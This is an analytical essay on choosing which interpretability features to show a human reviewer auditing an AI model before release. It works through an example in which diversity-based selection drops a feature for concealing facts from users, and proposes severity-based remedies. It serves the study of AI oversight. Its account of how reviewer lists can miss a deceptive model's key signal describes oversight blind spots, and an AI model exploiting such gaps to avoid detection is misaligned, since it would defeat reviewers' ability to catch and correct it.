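In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, positive or negative information about a product changed participants' opinions less when irrelevant information appeared with it. The article attributes this partly to the rules of conversation. People normally mention things because they matter, so listeners look for significance in whatever they hear. A reviewer may likewise assume that a feature for date formats is on the list because it matters. If the tool included it only for variety, the list should make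 that clear.

Later research casts doubt on the idea that irrelevant information always weakens useful information. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart conclude from two experiments that irrelevant details can cause dilution, remove it or reverse it, depending on how typical they are. They argue that the details in the 1981 experiments diluted the useful information by making the person described seem less typical of a group. Suppose someone is judging whether a student is likely to cheat and knows that the student has cheated before. An irrelevant detail that doesn't fit their idea of a cheat could weaken that evidence, while one that does fit could strengthen it.

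*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* also challenges the usual explanation, that people go wrong when they combine pieces of evidence. Its participants looked at simple visual patterns and gave numerical judgments of how strongly each piece of evidence favoured one answer over another. The study could therefore examine each piece separately, whereas most earlier experiments could show only that a judgment had become weaker or stronger.

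"Irrelevant" is therefore too broad a category for features on a list. A feature for legal boilerplate might make the assistant seem cautious and respectable, and so make E less alarming, while one for sales language might make the same reviewer more suspicious. A designer can't predict the effect from the similarity scores, because they don't measure how well a feature fits a reviewer's idea of a dishonest model.

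Worthless information can also lead people to ignore what they already know. In one experiment from the 1973 research, participants judged whether a man was an engineer or a lawyer. Some were told that he came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. With no description of the man, they sensibly put the chance that he was an engineer at 70% or 30%. When they read that "Dick" was 30, married, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues, which reveals nothing about his profession, both groups gave a median answer of 50%.

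A reviewer could make the same mistake with F and G (date formats). Suppose one in five earlier versions of the assistant had concealed facts. That rate is still relevant after the reviewer reads two uninformative features, but reading them could lead the reviewer to overlook it. The tool could display the rate next to the list, but this might not help, because the participants in the experiment also had the proportions in front of them and still ignored them once they had a description.

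### When people see a correct explanation

Even if a tool picks the right feature and describes it accurately, the reviewer may not understand what it means for the model's behaviour. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 people, who looked at wavy lines on a chart and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI system would assign to each. The correct class depended on whether the planted shape in one short stretch of the line was a peak or a valley. The rest of the line rose and fell at random, so it was hard to tell which stretch mattered.

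The explanation was a coloured highlight. For one group, it covered exactly the right stretch. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area was correct. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

With fully correct highlights, people were right 69% of the time on average. Of 51 participants, 23 were right at least 80% of the time, while many of the others did little better than guessing. Average accuracy fell to 62.5% when 85% of the highlighted area was correct, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. The difference between the fully correct and 85% groups was too uncertain to show whether a small error matters, but larger errors removed nearly all the benefit. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups was right more than 75% of the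 time.

Some people could use the explanation but could not say what they had learned. Of the 23 most accurate participants with correct highlights, only 12 described the rule correctly. Others thought they understood when they did not. In the group with 55% correct highlights, 37% said they understood how the AI system worked, compared with 59% of the group with fully correct highlights.

A reviewer might do better with a feature such as E, because "concealing facts from the user", unlike a stretch of a wavy line, has a clear meaning in ordinary language. But the AI system in this experiment used a single simple rule, and participants had 20 chances to practise with feedback, which a release reviewer doesn't get. Letting reviewers practise on models with known faults, then telling them what each feature revealed, could be as useful as a better selection rule.

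### Language models in place of reviewers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model, called a simulator, read the explanations instead. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used a simulator to test whether longer explanations help. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, saw a passage, a question and another model's answer. It then predicted how that model would answer a second question about the same passage, first without an explanation of the first answer and then with one.

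The explanations listed the parts of the passage that had most influenced the answer. Hong and Roth tested them on 1,204 pairs of questions for each of three models. The table shows how much the explanations raised the share of exactly correct predictions, averaged over the three models.

| What the explanation listed | Gain from the top item | Gain from the top three items |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 13.8 percentage points | 16.9 percentage points |
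| Sentences and their most important words | 8.6 percentage points | 8.1 percentage points |
| Words only | About zero | Slightly above zero |

Three sentences helped more than one, but the second and third together added only about a fifth as much as the first. Tripling the number of isolated words helped little, apparently because a word such as a name or date means little without context. If the same is true of SAE features, adding more two-word labels to a list may help less than adding one good example passage to an existing label.

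The middle row is the most relevant to redundancy. With one item, this format showed the simulator the same sentence as the first row, then repeated that sentence's most important words. The gain was about five percentage points smaller than in the first row, so repetition seems to have made a useful explanation worse. But the simulator was a language model, and a person might have ignored the extra words or found them helpful.

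*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with such results. The researchers asked four language models to predict the decisions of text classifiers, such as one that identifies a person's profession from a short biography. The researchers chose test cases so that each classifier was right on half and wrong on half. A language model that ignored the classifier and always gave the true answer would therefore match it 50% of the time.

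On several sets of texts, the simulators matched the classifiers more than 70% of the time given just a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifiers' decisions. They must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers, perhaps because the same texts confuse both. Explanations helped three of the simulators only slightly, and the fourth showed the reverse pattern.

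The quality of the explanations sometimes made no difference either. In one test, the simulator had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method's main clue about dentists was a concept described by words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", which counted in favour of that class. Another method's was a concept about professors and scholarship, which counted against it. The first concept is much easier to interpret, but both methods scored 71.2% on average.

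Poché and colleagues found that the obvious remedy, hiding the class names from the simulator, creates a different shortcut. When the simulator had to choose between labels such as "Class 1" and "Class 2", an explanation that only revealed which real class each label stood for scored higher than every genuine method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

Poché and colleagues hypothesize that simulators rely mainly on what they already know about the task, but their results do not prove that the simulators ignored the explanations. The large gains from whole sentences in Hong and Roth's experiment show that a simulator's predictions can change a lot when an explanation adds something useful.

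A developer who wants to compare top-k with a diversity rule could face the same problem. If the simulator also receives the assistant's conversations, it may detect the concealed facts there and recommend stopping the release whichever features the tool selects. Both rules would then look equally good. The developer should first run the simulator with no features and then with random ones, to check that the selection affects its decisions. Even a simulator that passes this check may not slow down at new concepts or become overconfident after three features about flattery, as a person might, so the developer would still need to test the chosen rule on people.

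## When variety pushes out the critical feature

Even well-trained reviewers can't act on a feature the tool never shows them. Unlike top-k ranking, a diversity rule can leave out a critical feature with a high relevance score because that feature resembles one already on the list.

### The example with a budget of four

With four places to fill, top-k shows A (flattery), B (praise of the user's work), D (deception in fiction) and E (concealing facts from the user), and the reviewer stops the release. MMR at λ = 0.5 also picks A first. The table shows how the remaining candidates then score, with each pick in bold.

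| Candidate | After A | After A, D | After A, D, F |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: Deception in fiction | **0.350** | | |
| E: Concealing facts from the user | 0.325 | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| F: Legal boilerplate | 0.150 | **0.150** | |
| G: Date formats | 0.125 | 0.125 | **0.125** |
| B: Praise of the user's work | −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| C: Agreeing with opinions | −0.050 | −0.050 | −0.050 |

The list is A, D, F and G, and the reviewer approves the release. E misses second place by only 0.025, but once D is on the list, E's similarity to D lowers its score by 0.45 and E drops to the bottom. Showing one or two more features wouldn't help, because MMR would pick B and C next and E last.

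Raising λ eventually brings E back. With D already picked, the scores of E and F are

E: 0.75λ − 0.9(1 − λ) = 1.65λ − 0.9

F: 0.40λ − 0.1(1 − λ) = 0.5λ − 0.1

E is ahead when 1.15λ is more than 0.8, which requires λ to be above about 0.70. At those values, B takes third place and E takes fourth, so the list contains A, B, D and E, the same four features that top-k shows. For these candidates, no value of λ produces a list that includes E and is more varied than the top-k list. With only three places, E never appears, because B has the same penalty and a higher relevance score.

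The value of 0.7 that Goldstein and Carbonell suggest for a focused search is only just high enough to keep E, which scores 0.255 while F scores 0.250. If the tool had measured the similarity of D and E as 0.92 instead of 0.90, it would have chosen F.

Some diversity measures would score the worse list higher. Wu and colleagues describe a family of measures that ignore relevance, including the average distance between all pairs of items on a list. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the MMR list scores 0.90 and the top-k list 0.63. A list of A, E, F and G would also score 0.90, so a list that reveals the fault can get the same score as one that hides it.

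### How a selection loses a critical feature

MMR leaves E out in this example because E resembles D, a harmless feature with a slightly higher relevance score. Raising E's relevance from 0.75 to 0.81 would move it from last place to second, and MMR would then pick A, E, F and G, leaving out D. Serious features may often have harmless neighbours like D, since a model trained on many novels probably has features for fictional crimes as well as real ones. Top-k doesn't penalize E for resembling D, but D can still take the last place on a list of three and leave E out.

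The similarity score may also be wrong for the reviewer's decision. D and E both involve hiding the truth, but the reviewer cares about who is being deceived. A measure based on directions or on the words in the labels could easily miss that difference. At λ = 0.5, E would get the fourth place only if its measured similarity to D were below 0.5. Top-k avoids this error because it doesn't use similarity. A better measure would help MMR, but features that differ in the way that matters to the reviewer can still be similar in nearly every other way.

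A coverage rule whose weights favour common features can drop a rare one without comparing it with any other. The SP-LIME method of Ribeiro and colleagues weights each component by the square root of its total across explanations. If every nonzero entry is 1, a component in 100 explanations has a weight of 10 and a component in one has a weight of 1. Suppose each explanation lists five components. A transcript with five common components that the reviewer has not yet seen adds 50 to the coverage, while one with four new common components and the only sign of concealment adds 41. If there are enough transcripts of the first kind to fill the budget, the reviewer never sees the concealment. Top-k has the same weakness if its relevance score measures how often a feature appears. It may be worse, because without the square root the ratio of the weights is 100 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

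Finally, the reviewer may see the critical feature but give it too little weight because of irrelevant features shown beside it. This can happen with top-k selection too, but a rule that rewards variety is more likely to add irrelevant features.

### Searches that get worse

Researchers have measured how often variety backfires in web search. The gains from rules that only penalize similarity, such as MMR, vary widely from one query to another. Rules that reward covering a query's possible meanings are more dependable, partly because a similarity penalty gives no credit to a page that covers several meanings.

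Average results can hide such failures. For example, Chen and Karger's net gain of 11 topics could mean 11 gained and none lost, or 40 gained and 29 lost.

TREC, a long-running series of public tests for search systems, changed its web search tasks in 2013 to address failures of this kind. As Collins-Thompson, Bennett and colleagues (2014) report in *TREC 2013 Web Track Overview*, the organisers replaced the diversity task with a "risk-sensitive" one. Systems had to improve on a baseline across all the queries while keeping the chance of a serious failure on any of them low. *On The Pluses and Minuses of Risk* gives the formula that TREC used:

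URisk = (1/c) × [Σ wins − (1 + α) × Σ losses]

Here *c* is the number of queries. A win is the amount by which the new system beats the baseline on a query, and a loss is the amount by which it falls short. The weight α sets how much more a loss counts than a win of the same size.

TREC's *Web Track, Risk-sensitive Task results* include a University of Glasgow system trained specifically to avoid losses. On a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the first 20 results, it beat one baseline by an average of 0.015 over 50 queries. With α set to 5, which adds a penalty of five times each loss, the result fell to −0.242. These two figures imply that, averaged over all 50 queries, losses were 0.051 and wins 0.066, so losses on some queries cancelled more than three-quarters of the gains on others. On a different score, which rewards covering several meanings, wins of 0.092 and losses of 0.089 almost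 balanced. These results show that a small average gain can hide much larger gains and losses, though they don't compare varied lists with unvaried ones.

An auditor could use the same formula to compare a diversity rule with top-k on models with planted faults. Suppose that, out of 100 models, the diversity rule shows the critical feature in 30 where top-k misses it, and misses it in 10 where top-k shows it. The diversity rule then scores 0.20 with α at 0 and −0.30 with α at 5.

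There is a good case for setting α to 0 in an audit, because a fault that reaches the public does the same harm whichever rule missed it. A search company has more reason to fear losses, since users notice when familiar results get worse. In an audit, the extra weight should go to more severe faults. If the 30 faults gained would each do 1 unit of harm and the 10 lost would each do 10, the diversity rule prevents 30 units of harm and lets through 100.

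Wang and Zhu's portfolio rule doesn't make this distinction, although it is also meant to reduce risk. It penalizes each item for the variance of its relevance estimate, so a feature that could be either disastrous or meaningless moves down the list.

Another option is to diversify results only for queries that seem ambiguous. In an audit, this would not have kept E among the features shown, because a release review is the kind of open-ended case in which the tool would diversify.

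### Missed second findings in radiology

People who find one problem are more likely to miss a second, even when both are in plain view. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast that proved to be cancer. A later scan showed a mass in her left breast, which was also cancer. When doctors reviewed her mammogram, they found a sign of the second tumour that everyone had overlooked.

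In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect with faint faces hidden in photographs of forests. Each of the 36 main scenes had three versions, one with a face that was easy to spot, one with a face that blended into the background, and one with both. Each participant saw only one version of each scene, so any difference in how often people found the hard-to-spot face came from the presence of the easy one.

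Sixty people with no medical training found the hard face 58.3% of the time when it appeared alone and 48.1% of the time when an easy face was also present. For 18 radiologists, the figures were 68.5% and 50.0%. Expertise clearly didn't remove the problem, but the size of the effect among radiologists is uncertain because the group was smaller than the researchers had estimated they needed.

People seem to miss hard faces after finding an easy one partly because they stop searching early. When untrained participants missed the hard face, they searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was the only one to find and 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy one. People who usually searched longer after finding an easy face also found more of the hard ones, with a correlation of 0.54.

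Earlier evidence was less clear. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* reports that the first test of the idea found that radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one. Hollingworth and colleagues discuss two other explanations that could apply alongside early stopping. A first finding may lead people to look for more of the same kind, or they may use up their attention trying to understand it.

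Flattery is easy for a reviewer to notice. Someone who reads A first may feel that they have found what is wrong with the assistant, or may read the remaining labels as further signs of flattery. Top-k is at least as prone to this problem as a diversity rule, because it puts E fourth, after two features about flattery. The effect is probably weaker with a list of four labels than when searching a forest, because the reviewer knows where every item is. *Why we still miss breast cancers* recommends surveying the whole image systematically before concentrating on the main abnormality. A reviewer could likewise read every label and record a first judgment of each before investigating any.

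Neither the search tests nor the radiology studies involved features of an AI model. They show that both kinds of loss happen, but not how often either would happen in an audit.

### Reserving a place for the most severe candidate

The most direct remedy is to keep a place for the feature that would be most serious if its label were accurate. Someone first gives each candidate a severity rating *h*. Suppose E gets 10, D gets 2 and the others get 1. The selection is then

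S = {the candidate with the highest h} + (B − 1) features chosen by MMR

In the example, E takes the reserved place. If MMR then fills the other three places at λ = 0.5 with E already on the list, it picks A, F and G. D drops off the list because its resemblance to E lowers its score to −0.05. The reviewer stops the release. If the tool instead ran MMR first and gave E the last place, E would displace date formats, and the list would be A, D, F and E.

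This takes up a quarter of the budget in every review, including reviews of models with nothing wrong. The loss is trivial here, because neither the feature for deception in fiction nor the one for date formats would have changed the decision. It would be greater if MMR's own list were full of useful features.

The method fails when several candidates have equally alarming labels. If D also received a 10 and the tool broke the tie by relevance, D would take the reserved place and push E off the list, as before. A tool could reserve more places, but a real dictionary might contain dozens of features rated 10.

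### Building severity into the score

Instead of setting a place aside, a tool could multiply each feature's relevance by its severity:

score(i) = rel(i) × h(i)

If relevance roughly measures how likely a feature is to matter, the product is an estimate of expected harm. The product is 7.5 for E, 1.6 for D, 0.90 for A and 0.85 for B, so top-k selection by this score would show all four, with E first.

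Using the score in MMR takes more care. The tool could divide every score by 7.5, the highest, to put it on the same scale as similarity. E would then score 1, but A would fall to 0.12 and G to 0.05. The gap between flattery and date formats would shrink from 0.55 to 0.07, so λ = 0.5 would no longer give relevance much influence among the remaining candidates. MMR again picks E, A, F and G. One very large severity rating can thus make MMR fill the rest of the list with whatever differs most from the features already picked. Large ratings also let features with small probabilities dominate the ranking. If a catastrophe is rated 1,000, a feature with a relevance of 0.01 outranks E.

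The same correction would work for coverage rules. A component that appears in one explanation would need more than ten times the severity of one that appears in 100 to outweigh it.

### Protecting the worst-covered concern

A more cautious rule judges a selection by the concern it covers least well:

maximize over S: min coverage(S, c), with the minimum over the concerns c

Here, as in IA-Select, a set's coverage of a concern is the probability that at least one feature in the set is useful for that concern. With the usefulness scores from the full list of concerns, the best set of four is again A, E, F and G. Its coverage is 0.90 for excess agreement, 0.75 for dishonesty and 0.61 for everything else. The rule includes E without anyone having to rate E's severity or estimate how likely dishonesty is.

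But half the list now goes to legal boilerplate and date formats, because "everything else" is the hardest concern to cover. A trivial concern with no good features can take up most of the list. The rule also gives no guidance when there are fewer places than concerns and the concerns share no features. With two places and three such concerns, at least one concern always has zero coverage, so every selection scores zero.

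Building the list one feature at a time fails for a similar reason. Any first pick leaves two concerns uncovered, so all seven candidates appear equally good. The tool has to compare whole sets instead, which is practical only when there are few candidates. Like every rule based on a list of concerns, this one protects only the concerns somebody listed.

Multiplying by severity makes trivial concerns matter less. The tool then minimizes the largest value of *h*(*c*) × (1 − coverage), with a severity of 10 for dishonesty and 1 for each of the others. This overcorrects because dishonesty still has the largest remaining harm even after E is on the list. The rule therefore adds D as well and leaves the choice of the last two features arbitrary.

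### Comparing only features of similar severity

A harmless feature can't replace a serious one if the tool never compares the two. It could divide the candidates into a severe group and an ordinary group, run MMR separately in each, and fill the list from the severe group first. The similarity used in the penalty becomes

sim′(i, j) = sim(i, j) if i and j are in the same group, and 0 otherwise

When E is the only feature in the severe group, the list is E, A, D and F. The reviewer sees both features about deception and can tell them apart more easily.

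This method also handles some mistakes better. If someone wrongly puts D in the severe group, D penalizes E, but E still comes second because it is the only other severe candidate, and the list is D, E, A and F. However, if the severe group has four or more dissimilar features, E could again come last, and nothing from the ordinary group would appear. Limiting how many places the severe group can fill would make room for ordinary features, but E could still come last.

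The table compares the four-feature lists that the remedies produce. In the last column, the tool treats D as equal to E in seriousness or, for the rule based on concerns, in usefulness.

| Remedy | Correct ratings | D mistaken for a serious feature |
|---|---|---|
| One reserved place, then MMR | E, A, F, G | D, A, F, G |
| Relevance × severity, top-k | E, D, A, B | D, E, A, B |
| Relevance × severity, MMR | E, A, F, G | D, E, A, F |
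| Worst-covered concern | A, E, F, G | A, F, G and either D or E |
| Severe group first, MMR within groups | E, A, D, F | D, E, A, F |

If someone mistakenly gave E a severity of 1, the overseer would not see it, whether the selection used a reserved place, a severe group or the severity-weighted version of MMR.

### Showing what was left out

Some remedies don't depend on severity ratings. A tool could show a relevance-ranked list beside the varied one, and some students in Goldstein and Carbonell's pilot study saw a use for both. In the example, the two lists of four contain six different features, A, B, D, E, F and G, including the critical one, E. But the reviewer then has to read six features instead of four. If the reviewer can read only four, two from each method, the relevance list supplies A and B, MMR then adds D and F, and E is still missing.

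A cheaper option is to report how many features the diversity rule passed over:

omitted = the number of features not shown whose relevance is higher than that of the least relevant feature shown

This number is always zero for top-k, apart from ties. It is three for the MMR list, because B, C and E all have higher scores than G. The number measures how far the rule departs from ranking by relevance, and a reviewer can read it in a second or two. It could also appear beside the feature responsible, for example "Deception in fiction (1 similar feature not shown)".

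However, a reviewer who sees only the number of omitted features has no reason to suspect that the important one is among them. Most omitted features will be real repeats, as B and C are, and a reviewer who checks a few of them may stop checking. Naming the most severe omitted feature would be more useful, but the tool would then need severity ratings after all.

### Ranking by risk when people can review only a fraction

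*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) shows how much the choice of ranking matters when people can check only some cases. Mei and Ma trained simple classifiers to recognise harmful prompts from the SAE features active in two language models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then changed the test prompts without changing the requests, for instance by adding an irrelevant sentence or altering the punctuation, and some of these changes made the classifier give the wrong answer.

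Suppose a person could review 10% or 20% of the cases. Mei and Ma ranked the cases in several ways and counted how many of the classifier's errors fell within that share. Three of the rankings used these measures:

- The clean margin is how far the classifier's score for the original prompt is on the correct side of its cutoff.
- The residual margin is the average margin after the prompt has been changed. Mei and Ma calculated it from one set of changes and tested it on another.
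- The size of the feature changes is how much the most consistently affected features rose or fell, whatever effect this had on the classifier.

The fourth ranking adjusted the size of the changes for how heavily the classifier relied on the features. The table gives the results for Gemma.

| Cases ranked by | Errors caught, 10% reviewed | Errors caught, 20% reviewed | Harmful prompts missed by the classifier but caught, 20% reviewed |
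|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest residual margin | 85.1% | 94.1% | 90.9% |
| Lowest clean margin | 41.3% | 68.9% | 60.9% |
| Size of changes, adjusted for the classifier | 32.1% | 47.6% | 49.5% |
| Size of changes | 11.0% | 18.8% | 18.2% |

Ranking cases by the size of their feature changes caught no more errors than reviewing a random 20% of cases, which would catch about 20% of the errors. Ranking by how close the classifier was to a wrong decision caught nearly all of them. This supports scoring features by how much they affect the decision rather than by how much their activity has changed.

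A real review could not achieve the best result, though, because calculating the margin requires the correct answer for every prompt, and a reviewer who had those answers would not need to look for errors. The study also had no human reviewers. It counted every error among the selected cases as caught, which assumes that a person would always recognise it. The items were prompts, not features, and Mei and Ma did not test a rule for making the selection more varied.

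They also selected 20 features for each case by how much each had shifted the classifier's score. On new versions of the prompts, those 20 accounted for 94% of the total effect in Gemma and 92% in Llama. Features chosen by the size and consistency of their changes accounted for only 43% and 56%. A short list can therefore explain most of a decision if the features are ranked by a score tied to that decision. It can still omit a rare critical feature, whose effect might be in the remaining 6% or 8%.

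### When severity ratings are wrong

The main objection to the severity-based remedies is that severity is also hard to judge. A rating usually starts from a label, and labels are sometimes wrong. Even Mei and Ma's classifiers, trained on 1,200 labelled prompts, missed 23.3% of the harmful prompts in Gemma and 33.3% in Llama before anyone reworded them. They also wrongly flagged 7.3% and 6.0% of the harmless ones.

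False alarms are a problem because critical features are rare. Suppose a dictionary search produces 1,000 candidates, two of them critical, and a severity rater has the same error rates as the Gemma classifier. The rater would flag about 1.5 of the two critical features and about 73 harmless ones. If the tool filled the reserved place with a randomly chosen flagged feature, that feature would be critical only 2% of the time. Reading all the flagged features at a minute each would take well over an hour.

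A place on the list that is filled correctly 2% of the time is ten times as good as one filled at random from the 1,000 candidates, and it is probably a better use of the budget than date formats. But some of the false alarms will delay safe models. After dozens of false alarms in the same position, the reviewer may also start to skip it, and would then miss E even when the tool had put it first.

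A second check can make the alarms more reliable. The tool could, for example, strengthen each flagged feature and test whether the assistant's behaviour gets worse. If this test had the same error rates as the ratings and made its mistakes independently, about 18% of the features flagged by both would be critical. But requiring both would miss 41% of the critical features, compared with 23% for the ratings alone. The tool should therefore use the second check to decide which flagged features to show first, and keep the others available in case the reviewer has time.
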